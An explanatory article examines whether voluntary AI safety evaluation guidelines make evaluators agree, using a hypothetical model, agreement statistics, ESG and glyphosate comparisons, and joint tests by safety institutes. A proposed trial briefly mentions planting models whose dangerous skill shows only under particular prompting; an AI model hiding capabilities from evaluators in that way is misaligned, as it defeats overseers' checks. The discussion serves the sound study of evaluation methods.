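# Do voluntary shared guidelines make AI safety evaluators reach consistent judgements?

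## What voluntary evaluation guidelines prescribe and what they leave open

A voluntary evaluation guideline for artificial intelligence is a shared document about how to test an advanced AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour, how to report the findings, or what to do about them. Nobody is legally required to follow it. Most of these guidelines cover large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. They are written for evaluators, which may be the company that built the model, a government institute, or an outside organisation, often a small nonprofit. Governments and companies have produced many of them since the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

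Guidelines are generally meant to reduce evaluators' mistakes and to help different evaluators reach comparable judgements about the same system. But two people who follow the same instructions can still get different test scores (results), grade the same answer differently on a written scale (ratings), or agree on both and make opposite choices about releasing the model (decisions). Whether a shared document can prevent this depends first on how much of the evaluators' work it covers.

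### One model, two evaluators

Suppose a developer wants outside evaluators to test its model, Osprey, before selling it. A government institute and a private consultancy each agree to do so, and both use *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They wrote the document for third-party evaluators, those outside the company that made the model.

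The work starts with a risk scenario, a short account of how the model could end up causing harm. Both evaluators worry that Osprey would help somebody break into a hospital's computers, but the institute pictures a teenager with no training, while the consultancy pictures a criminal gang that already employs two programmers. The Network advises evaluators to decide first why they are testing and then to define precisely what they want to measure, but it supplies no scenarios. Its members have not agreed that every evaluation needs one. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the members' 2025 meeting in San Diego, lists the use of "risk models" among the open questions, since some evaluations only measure how well a model does on public question sets.

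Evaluators next choose a test, and many use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Network gives thorough advice on choosing one: evaluators should survey what exists, read some of the items, check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model saw the answers in training. Two careful evaluators could do all of this and still choose different benchmarks. But suppose both choose the same one, a set of 200 hacking puzzles whose answers a computer can verify.

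Elicitation, the third step, is the prompting, tools and other effort that bring out what a model can do. A badly worded prompt, or a tight limit on how long the model may reason, can make a capable model look weak, so evaluators experiment with both. The Network warns them not to experiment on the items that will produce the final score, and suggests a split: two to five items for a first look, 70–80% of the set for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. For 200 puzzles that leaves 40 to 60. If Osprey solves 15 out of 50, its score is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. Two evaluators who draw different sets of 50 could therefore report visibly different scores without having done anything differently. (The Network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items usually matters more.)

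Evaluators also choose how much reasoning the model may do, how much randomness goes into its answers, which company's servers run it, and whether its safeguards are on. For nearly all of these settings, the advice is to record the choice and justify it. The Network is firm that scoring criteria and graders should be the same for every model in a comparison. It is much less firm about prompts and settings, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. Identical prompts would probably bring the two evaluators' scores closer together, but might make both wrong. Tuned prompts should give more accurate scores, but the scores would then also depend on each evaluator's tuning skill and budget.

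One instruction does push evaluators towards similar scores. Because a model can run in a degraded state without anyone noticing, the Network tells evaluators to check that their early results are broadly in line with the developer's published scores or with other evaluations, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a reasonable way to catch a broken setup, but some later agreement between an evaluator and a developer may come from the evaluator having looked harder for errors when their results differed.

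Scoring is the fourth step, and the choice of scoring rule can affect the result more than all the earlier steps. Suppose Osprey has a 3 in 10 chance of solving any given puzzle on each attempt, and both evaluators allow five attempts. The same answers can then be scored in three ways. The average success rate is 30%. If a puzzle counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, a rule that evaluators call pass@5, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If most of the attempts must succeed, the expected score is about 16%.

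The Network advises evaluators to choose the rule that fits what they set out to measure, and to document it. The consultancy has in mind a patient gang of professionals who can try five times and keep whatever works, so it reports 83%. The institute has in mind a teenager who it thinks will give up after one failure, so it reports 30%. Both followed the guideline, but their results differ because it requires evaluators to have a purpose and lets them choose it.

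Open-ended answers are harder to grade than puzzles with checkable answers. Evaluators grade open-ended answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria and score levels, and the grader is often another language model. The Network wants evaluators to validate such a grader against human judgements on a sample of answers. It also suggests using several graders and calculating how much they agree, but does not specify how much agreement is enough.

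The guidelines leave open how to interpret a result and what to do about it. They don't settle whether 83% means that Osprey would get a gang into a hospital's network or, if it does, whether the developer should hold the model back, add safeguards, or sell it anyway. The Network states that interpreting results is outside the document's scope. Some of its advice still helps with interpretation, such as collecting human scores for comparison so that a reader can tell whether 10% on a test is strong or poor. But the institute and the consultancy have no shared guidance on the question the developer asked.

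### Four kinds of guidance

The Network's document is a procedure for running a test. Other documents serve different purposes, and readers can easily expect one kind to provide what only another could.

| Kind of guidance | Steps it covers | What it leaves to the people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure: how to run a test | Choice of test, elicitation, scoring | Which scenario matters and what a score means |
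| Reporting checklist: what to disclose | Every step up to interpretation, but only as a matter of disclosure | The choices themselves |
| Threshold: the level of capability or risk at which a decision changes | The passage from interpretation to decision | How to measure whether a model has reached the level |
| Commitment to act: what a signatory promises to do | Decision, and sometimes a duty to assess risk at all | The tests, and often the threshold too |

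A single document can combine several kinds of guidance. It would determine what two evaluators of Osprey should conclude only if it covered every step from the scenario to the decision and defined the threshold by a particular test. No current document does this.

### Procedures and their scope

The Network's document covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and mostly tests of capability. The Network excludes a long list of other methods:

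- red-teaming, in which testers attack a system's safeguards to find weak points;
- agentic evaluations, in which the model uses tools and works through long tasks on its own;
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have, say, only an internet search;
- assessments that need specialists to judge whether a model can do professional work, and the new field of "open-world" evaluations.

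Evaluators who build their own tests get no guidance on that either. The Network explains that a new third-party evaluator will probably run automated evaluations first, and it refers readers to other documents for several of the excluded methods. It also notes that many of its practices apply to agents. Still, the exclusions matter a good deal for Osprey. An uplift study would test directly whether the model helps the teenager, and an agentic test would show whether the model could carry out the break-in by itself. The 200 puzzles are a stand-in for both. The Network warns that automation creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. Guidelines may have a similar bias, with agreement coming first on the tests that are easiest to standardise.

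Much of the Network's text builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and standards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced this draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. The third part goes a step beyond the Network's document, though analysing a score is not the same as deciding what to do about it. NIST also asked readers which of its practices were already established and which were only emerging, so NIST itself was not sure how much of the draft was settled.

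NIST has since begun to fill one of the gaps. On 24 November 2026 it requested comments on another draft, as its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that a US executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal bodies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows.

By contrast, the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a third NIST draft, AI 200-2, as a structured way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This makes sense for a hospital and a bank that each want to know whether a system suits their own work. But two organisations that follow such a method well will end up with different tests, so there is no reason to expect their scores to match.

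None of these texts has legal force. NIST calls its guidelines voluntary, and the 800-2 and uplift drafts were released for comment rather than adoption. The Network's document is advisory, with no signatories or penalties. Network members have also tested some models jointly, which checks their methods better than the document can.

### What evaluators should disclose

In a blog post for the Network, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's federal department for innovation and industry (ISED) proposes that every report state at least the purpose of the test and the contexts it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. The post gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87%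 may be no better.

ISED also lists what evaluators should withhold. Some test questions contain dangerous information about weapons or cyberattacks, and a full account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would show others how to repeat it. A published test can also end up in the training data of later models, after which a high score means little. ISED therefore proposes giving governments and developers more detail than the public. These proposals come from one member and are not binding, even on Canadian evaluators.

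If both of Osprey's evaluators had followed the Canadian list, a reader could have seen at once why one reported 30% and the other 83%. That would have been very useful, but the two numbers would still have differed, and anyone who saw only the headline figures would not have known why.

The wider Network supports the same general approach. According to UK AISI, members agreed in San Diego that evaluations need clear objectives and should in principle be repeatable. They also agreed that evaluators should fit their settings to the type of test, check the quality of their results, report each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty, make headline findings understandable to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures when testing. Evaluators seem unlikely to object to any of these principles.

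The questions left open affect how comparable evaluations are. Besides the one about risk models, members did not settle what evaluators should prioritise when money and time are short, what information they should share, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. They thought report templates could be useful but did not agree on how flexible these should be. A rigid template would let readers compare two reports line by line, but it would fit some kinds of test badly. ISED adds that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming, and the Canadian post favours flexible templates.

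Some evaluators have adopted their own checklist. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, describes AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" with questions about access and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, used it to disclose how it had assessed OpenAI's Astra model. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI had agreed to five, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. Using the checklist made the shortfall public but could not get SecureBio more time.

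### Thresholds and promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are mostly about decisions, which the documents discussed so far barely cover. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments at a summit in Seoul, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first 16 companies to sign, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which risks the company tests for and what it will do when they appear.

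*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, contains eight numbered commitments. Companies commit to assess risks across a model's life and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also commit to explain how they chose these thresholds and to say in advance what they will do if a model reaches one. If they cannot keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they commit not to develop or deploy it.

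The strength of this promise depends on where the threshold sits, and each company sets its own, with input from governments "as appropriate". The right threshold depends on the consequences of a wrong decision and who would bear them, which companies may well judge differently. The commitments prescribe no tests. Companies are responsible for assessing whether their own models have crossed a threshold, and are expected to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

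The commitments are explicitly voluntary and contain no penalty. Companies may also change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. In the same announcement, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked for thresholds that are "interoperable" across companies and countries. Governments seemed to want this too. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that 27 nations agreed at the end of the summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

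The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the only one of these guidelines with legal force. The European Commission published the final version of the Code's safety and security chapter on 10 July 2025. The Network notes that one appendix requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (sound method), external validity (results that hold outside the test) and reproducibility. These requirements describe properties of a good test, so two companies could meet all three with quite different tests.

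Signing the code is voluntary, and it mainly gives a company a recognised way to show that it has met legal duties that apply anyway. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the risks. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, a signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard exists. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act's duties, but not for declining to sign. According to NPR, the Act recommends that large developers engage third-party evaluators but does not require it.

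US President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models do what people intend), have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements; Trump described it as "morally binding". According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves.

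The wording of the audit clause matters more for consistency than the number of layers. The auditor is to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. One firm could block nearly every request about hacking and another only the worst, and both could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so for now the companies under audit are also writing the standards.

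## What counts as a consistent judgement and how agreement is measured

Suppose the companies and their auditors settle on one standard, and the institute and the consultancy both use it to test Osprey. Whether the standard made the two more consistent may depend on which of their judgements we compare.

Consistency, or agreement, is the degree to which independent evaluators give the same result, rating or decision for the same case. Two test results rarely match exactly, so agreement depends on whether the gap between them is bigger than chance would produce. If two evaluators each use 50 puzzles and get scores of 30% and 40%, chance could easily explain the gap, because its 95% margin is about 19 points either way. A small test can therefore make evaluators look consistent even when their methods differ. With 1,000 puzzles each, the margin would be about 4 points, and chance would no longer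 plausibly explain the gap.

Two ratings can nearly match, since a 3 and a 4 on a five-level risk scale are closer than a 1 and a 5, but two decisions usually either match or don't. If a developer has promised to hold back any model that scores 35% or more, scores of 34% and 36% lead to opposite decisions, although hardly anybody would call those scores inconsistent.

The institute and the consultancy could also agree on one of these things and on nothing else:

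| They agree only on | Institute | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| The result | 30%, high risk, hold back | 30%, moderate risk, release |
| The rating | 30%, high risk, hold back | 83%, high risk, release with safeguards |
| The decision | 30%, moderate risk, hold back | 83%, high risk, hold back |

If the institute and the consultancy agree only on the result, the consultancy might think that hospitals' defences would stop most of the attacks Osprey could help with. If they agree only on the rating, both may see a serious danger, but the consultancy trusts the safeguards. If they agree only on the decision, the institute might have run out of time to finish its tests, while the consultancy finished and found the results worrying. A regulator who saw only the final advice would count the last case as perfect agreement, even though another week of testing might have changed the institute's advice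 and ended the agreement.

### Agreement and accuracy

Accuracy is the degree to which a judgement matches the truth, and evaluators can agree closely while all being wrong. Suppose the correct score for Osprey is 60%. Five evaluators who share a weak prompt report 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 32%. Five others, who each chose their own prompts and graders, report 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Statisticians split the average squared error of each group into two parts, the error that the group shares (bias) and the spread of its judgements (variance):

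mean squared error = bias² + variance

This comes to 30² + 2 = 902 for the evaluators with the shared prompt and 0² + 200 = 200 for the others. The second group disagrees more but is much more accurate, and its average is exactly right. Comparing evaluators with one another reveals only the variance, so a guideline that gave everyone the same weak prompt would look like a success.

If two evaluators are answering the same question and it has a right answer, disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. If they make opposite decisions on 14% of models, their average error rate must be at least 7%. If they agree on every model, their error rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

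People still measure agreement, partly because it is hard to check whether judgements are correct. Anyone with two sets of judgements can compare them, but nobody can observe how many hospitals Osprey would have helped criminals attack if the developer had released it.

### Glyphosate: a disagreement or two questions?

Evaluators can also appear to disagree because they answered different questions. A famous disagreement about glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, is a good test case because people have often explained it this way.

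In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the European Union, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. According to Reuters' *Mixed message on weed-killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty* (2015), specialists thought both bodies were probably right, each in its own context. IARC had assessed hazard, or whether a substance can cause cancer, while EFSA had assessed risk, which also depends on how much of it people encounter. GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports, also explains that IARC's categories express the strength of the evidence, and that a person's chance of developing cancer depends on the type and extent of exposure.

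Another difference was that IARC had looked at both glyphosate and the commercial products that contain it, while EFSA considered glyphosate alone. EFSA (2015) wrote that this distinction "mainly explains" why the two bodies weighed the data differently. Some of the products had damaged DNA in studies, and EFSA thought their other ingredients were the likely cause.

Those explanations don't account for all of the disagreement. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assessed the hazard of glyphosate, as IARC had, but concluded in 2022 that it did not meet the agency's criteria for a carcinogen, as Brussels Signal (2023) reported. The distinction between glyphosate and the products doesn't remove the conflict either, because IARC reached the same hazard conclusion for both, according to GreenFacts.

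Some of the remaining gap may be because ECHA had seven more years of studies to draw on and applied its own criteria. The rest looks like disagreement about the evidence. IARC gave weight to unusual tumours in animals and pointed out that many regulators rely primarily on industry data.

Counting the agencies on each side doesn't show who is right either. EFSA used ECHA's classification in its later assessment, so their agreement on this point isn't independent confirmation. The question is still open. On 30 June 2025 the European Commission asked both agencies to evaluate new cancer data from the Global Glyphosate Study, and in March 2026 EFSA published the minutes of a meeting about the findings.

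The same check works on Osprey's scores of 30% and 83%. If the institute rescored its answers by the consultancy's rule, it would expect to get about 83% too. The two agreed about what Osprey can do but disagreed about which attacker to worry about, and comparing their scores would not have shown this.

### Three statistics

Once evaluators are answering the same question, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which they match. Suppose the institute and the consultancy each judge the same 100 models:

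| | Consultancy accepts | Consultancy rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Institute accepts | 85 | 7 |
| Institute rejects | 7 | 1 |

The two evaluators agree on 86 of the 100 models, so raw agreement is 86%. This is weak evidence of consistent judgement because each evaluator accepts 92 models, and two evaluators who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they choose their rejections at random.

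Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is an attempt to correct for this. Its formula compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

By chance, both evaluators would accept a given model with probability 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.846, and both would reject it with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.006, so expected agreement is about 85.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these two evaluators do barely better than chance.

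Statisticians call high raw agreement with a low kappa the "kappa paradox", and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes it to one outcome dominating. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a veterinary example in which two eye specialists examined 60 dogs and advised whether to breed from them, using a shared grading scheme and without seeing each other's grades. They agreed on 88% of the left eyes, but nearly all the verdicts were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the agreed verdicts were about half "yes" and half "no", with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

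So kappas from two studies aren't comparable if rejections are rare in one and common in the other. But kappa can still be high when most cases get the same verdict. Most of the right eyes also got a "yes", yet kappa for them was 0.91 because the specialists mostly picked out the same few bad eyes.

For AI safety, those few bad cases are the ones that matter. The institute and the consultancy issued 16 rejections between them, but only one model received a rejection from both. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on "yes" and "no" verdicts separately, which makes this easy to see. Agreement on rejections is twice the number of joint rejections divided by all rejections, here 2/16 or 12.5%. The same calculation for acceptances gives 170/184, about 92%. If only a few models in a hundred are dangerous, the 12.5% is a much better guide than the 86% overall agreement to whether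 both evaluators would catch them.

Kappa in its basic form is for categories such as accept and reject. For numerical grades, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. When graders rate the danger of several models, the variance of interest is the real difference between models, and the unwanted variance comes from the graders. There are two common versions:

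consistency ICC = σ²(models) / [σ²(models) + σ²(noise)]

absolute-agreement ICC = σ²(models) / [σ²(models) + σ²(graders) + σ²(noise)]

Here σ² means variance, and σ²(graders) measures how much graders differ in overall harshness. Suppose one grader gives four models 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and another gives the same models 4, 6, 8 and 10. The consistency ICC is 1 because they rank and space the models identically. But the first grader is always two points harsher. The variance between models is about 6.7 and the variance between graders is 2, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 6.7/8.7, or about 0.77. If the developer holds back any model rated 7 or more, the graders disagree about the third model. A developer or regulator therefore needs a stronger kind of consistency than the consistency ICC measures. Liljequist and colleagues advise researchers to report both ICCs whenever they differ.

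The ICC also depends on how much the graded models differ from each other. With a noise variance of 1, the consistency ICC is 0.9 for a varied set of models whose variance is 9, and 0.5 for a set of similar models whose variance is 1. The same graders, with the same skill, would get a much lower ICC if they rated only the latest models from the leading companies and those models were about equally dangerous.

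Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 models above, Dₒ is 0.14 and Dₑ is about 0.148, which gives an alpha of about 0.05, the same as kappa. But alpha is more flexible, because it works with any number of raters and with categories, ranks or numbers, as *K-Alpha Calculator* explains. On a numerical scale, researchers usually square the gap between two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 3 against a 4. Alpha can also handle missing data, which is useful when few evaluators have tested every model. Its main drawback, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, is that it doesn't distinguish a systematic difference between raters from random variation. Unlike the two versions of the ICC, it can't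 show whether one grader is harsher.

Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.8, and treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Similar cut-offs exist for kappa, but Kowalska and colleagues warn that these are somewhat arbitrary. Their kappa of 0.18 would count as "slight" agreement on one published scale and "poor" on another.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

A coefficient measures how much evaluators disagree but doesn't explain why. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case and classify it by source.

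*Level noise* is the difference between evaluators' averages. The grader who is always two points harsher produces only level noise. *Pattern noise* arises when evaluators react differently to particular cases. The institute might grade models that write malware especially harshly, while the consultancy is harsher on models that write convincing scam emails, even if their average grades are identical. *Occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgements. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

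Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating relates to how well the employee performed, and that the rest is noise. If he meant a quarter of the variance, that corresponds to an absolute-agreement ICC of about 0.25.

The division also fits the statistical model behind the ICC, in which each grade is a sum:

grade = overall average + this model's danger + this grader's severity + this grader's reaction to this model + leftover error

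A grader's overall severity is level noise, a grader's reaction to a particular model is pattern noise, and the leftover error is roughly occasion noise. Level noise affects only the absolute-agreement ICC, so a gap between that and the consistency ICC reveals it. Pattern and occasion noise are harder to separate. If each grader sees each case once, an odd grade could reflect a settled opinion or a temporary lapse, and researchers have to present some cases twice to find out which.

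Different kinds of noise probably need different remedies. Sample answers with agreed grades could lead harsh and lenient graders to give similar grades. Reducing pattern noise seems to require more precise criteria, because if a rubric leaves open whether malware is worse than a scam, each grader will decide alone. An evaluator can reduce occasion noise without a shared document by grading every answer several times and averaging the grades, which is cheap when the grader is a language model.

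### Scope, measurement and weight

Unlike the graders discussed so far, organisations that rate something as broad as "safety" may not all be assessing the same thing. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) studied this problem in ESG ratings, which investors use to judge how well companies perform on environmental, social and governance matters.

Berg and colleagues compared the ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings that six agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and Krippendorff's alpha for all six was 0.55, well below the usual minimum. Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, correlate at 0.99. Berg and colleagues explain that credit ratings agree more because they have a clear target, the probability of default, and because financial reporting standards have had a century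 to mature. AI evaluators have neither a similarly clear target nor mature standards.

The six agencies used 709 indicators in all, from 38 at one agency to 282 at another. The researchers sorted these into 64 categories and looked for three sources of disagreement:

- **Scope:** one agency counts something that another ignores, such as lobbying.
- **Measurement:** two agencies assess the same thing with different indicators. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
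- **Weight:** the agencies consider different things important, so that labour practices count for more than lobbying at one agency but not at another.

To separate the effects of scope, measurement and weight, the researchers estimated how much weight each agency gave each category, then split the difference between each pair of ratings into three parts. The scope part came from categories that only one of the two agencies covered. They calculated the measurement part by applying identical weights to the categories both agencies covered, so that any difference there had to come from the scores. The rest of the difference between the ratings was due to weight.

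On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Giving every agency the same priorities would therefore have removed little of the disagreement, even though their priorities differed a good deal. The three most important categories at KLD were climate risk management, product safety and pay, while at Moody's they were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. An alternative method of calculation made scope as important as measurement, so the split between those two is uncertain, but weight was minor under both methods.

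The agencies' scores correlated at only 0.59 even on whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, which is a matter of public record. On lobbying, the scores of Sustainalytics and Moody's were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", which psychologists call a halo effect. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. An AI evaluator who generally trusts a developer could make the same mistake.

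These agencies did not share a guideline. Each had its own indicators and its own way of combining them, so the study can't show how much disagreement a guideline would have removed. It does suggest that a guideline would need to cover scope, measurement and weight. For AI evaluators, scope is the list of dangers they test for, measurement is the choice of test, elicitation and scoring, and weight is how much each danger counts towards the verdict. Competing scorecards of AI companies could differ in the same ways. If the proportions were similar for AI evaluations, which is very uncertain, agreeing that biological weapons matter more than scams would achieve little by itself. Procedures like the Network's, which deal mostly with measurement, would address the largest source of disagreement.

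Results for one pair of agencies hint that sharing data might reduce the proportion of disagreement that comes from measurement. KLD and MSCI belonged to the same company and probably used very similar data, and measurement accounted for only 17% of their disagreement, against 81% for scope. These are shares of the total, so they don't show that KLD and MSCI disagreed less overall.

Even so, some of the same researchers oppose standardised ESG ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that a standard would make an imperfect measure permanent, encourage companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. In the earlier formula, a standard would reduce the variance but not the bias.

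### A trial of guidelines

None of these statistics can show that a guideline caused evaluators to agree. The two eye specialists shared a grading scheme, but nobody graded the same dogs without it, so how much the scheme helped is unknown. AI evaluators who follow the same guideline may have learned the work at the same few organisations, and might have agreed without it.

A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Researchers would prepare perhaps 60 case files, each a full record of the tests on one model, including its scores, settings, sample answers and safeguards. Every evaluator would judge the same files independently. The files would omit the names of the model and its developer to limit the halo effect. Kowalska and colleagues found that kappa is most stable when each verdict makes up between a quarter and three quarters of the total, so the files should include a much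 larger share of dangerous models than evaluators normally see.

The researchers would then assign evaluators at random to one of three groups:

- The **no-guideline group** works as it normally would.
- The **guideline group** follows a shared guideline that leaves the final threshold open.
- The **threshold group** follows the same guideline plus a prescribed threshold, such as "reject any model that solves more than half of the puzzles within five attempts".

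Each evaluator would give every model a risk rating and a decision. If the guideline group agreed more than the no-guideline group, the guideline would probably be the reason. Any further gain in agreement in the threshold group would come from the threshold. A few files could appear twice, with superficial details changed, to measure occasion noise, which is how much an evaluator's judgement of the same case varies from one occasion to another.

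Some of the agreement in the threshold group would be trivial. If a file gives a score of 83% and the rule is to reject anything above 50%, every evaluator who follows the rule will reject the model. The trial would therefore also need to measure accuracy. Researchers could include models deliberately trained to have a dangerous skill, some of which score below the threshold because they show the skill only when prompted in a particular way. If the threshold group agreed more often than the others but also missed more of these models, the threshold would have increased agreement but reduced accuracy.

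Because every evaluator would receive identical files containing the same scores, the trial could test agreement on ratings and decisions but not on results. To test agreement on results, the trial would have to give evaluators access to the models themselves and let them choose their own prompts, settings and scoring rules. The AEF-1 standard suggests 20 business days for an independent evaluation. At that rate, each evaluator would need about five years to evaluate 60 models, so this part of the trial would have to be limited to three or four models.

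Finding enough evaluators might be even harder. A group of ten has 45 pairs to compare, but each person is in nine of them, so one person with unusual judgements could noticeably lower the group's agreement. Extra case files wouldn't help with that. Experienced evaluators may also have already read the Network's document or something like it. If the no-guideline group already knew most of the advice, the trial would understate what the guideline does for people who are new to it.

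## Evaluators using the same tests or rubric

The closest thing to such a trial so far is a series of joint exercises in which members of the International Network tested the same AI models. No comparison group worked without a shared plan, so the exercises can't show how much sharing one helped. But the differences that remained between the evaluators are informative, because they were trying hard to agree.

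| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore (the language test: US only) |
| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks, in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each |
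| Third, 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models acting as agents | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
| Third, 2025: hacking | Two unnamed open models acting as agents | 119 hacking puzzles | UK, European Union and Australia |

### Settings that had to match

The first exercise began with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. The model still scored 89.9% in the Singapore institute's test and 96.4% in the American institute's.

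The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. The gap came from two settings unrelated to maths: how much text the model could write, and how the software extracted the final answer. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%, and the widest gap between any two institutes fell from 6.5 points to 1.6.

Correcting the fault behind the low score improved both agreement and accuracy here, but the institutes needed each other's results to notice it. The instruction "Eight examples, step-by-step reasoning" left out the two settings that mattered, though it seems fairly complete. Singapore AISI mentions registering the settings in advance as one way to avoid such omissions.

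The reading test, SQuAD2.0, had no faults. It includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to check whether the model makes something up. The British institute scored the model at 73.3, Singapore's at 77.5 and the American one at 82.7 (F1 scores, which reward answers that are complete and contain nothing extra). The American institute asked the model for step-by-step reasoning, wrote more detailed instructions and spent longer improving them. The other two used basic instructions, and Singapore's added four examples.

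The institutes had varied their prompts on purpose, so the gap of more than nine points doesn't mean that they failed to coordinate. It suggests how much evaluators' choices can change the score on the same test. None of the three scores was a mistake, and the institutes dealt with the differences by reporting how performance varied with the prompt. Both tests were easy for good models. The gap might well be larger on a harder test, where a good prompt can help a model more.

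By the third exercise, the evaluators agreed on settings before they started. For the hacking tests, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common baseline of ten attempts at each puzzle, up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, the same tools for running commands and code, and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's output is. The UK institute suggested code for converting each model's messages into a standard format. The institutes then divided the work of changing one setting at a time.

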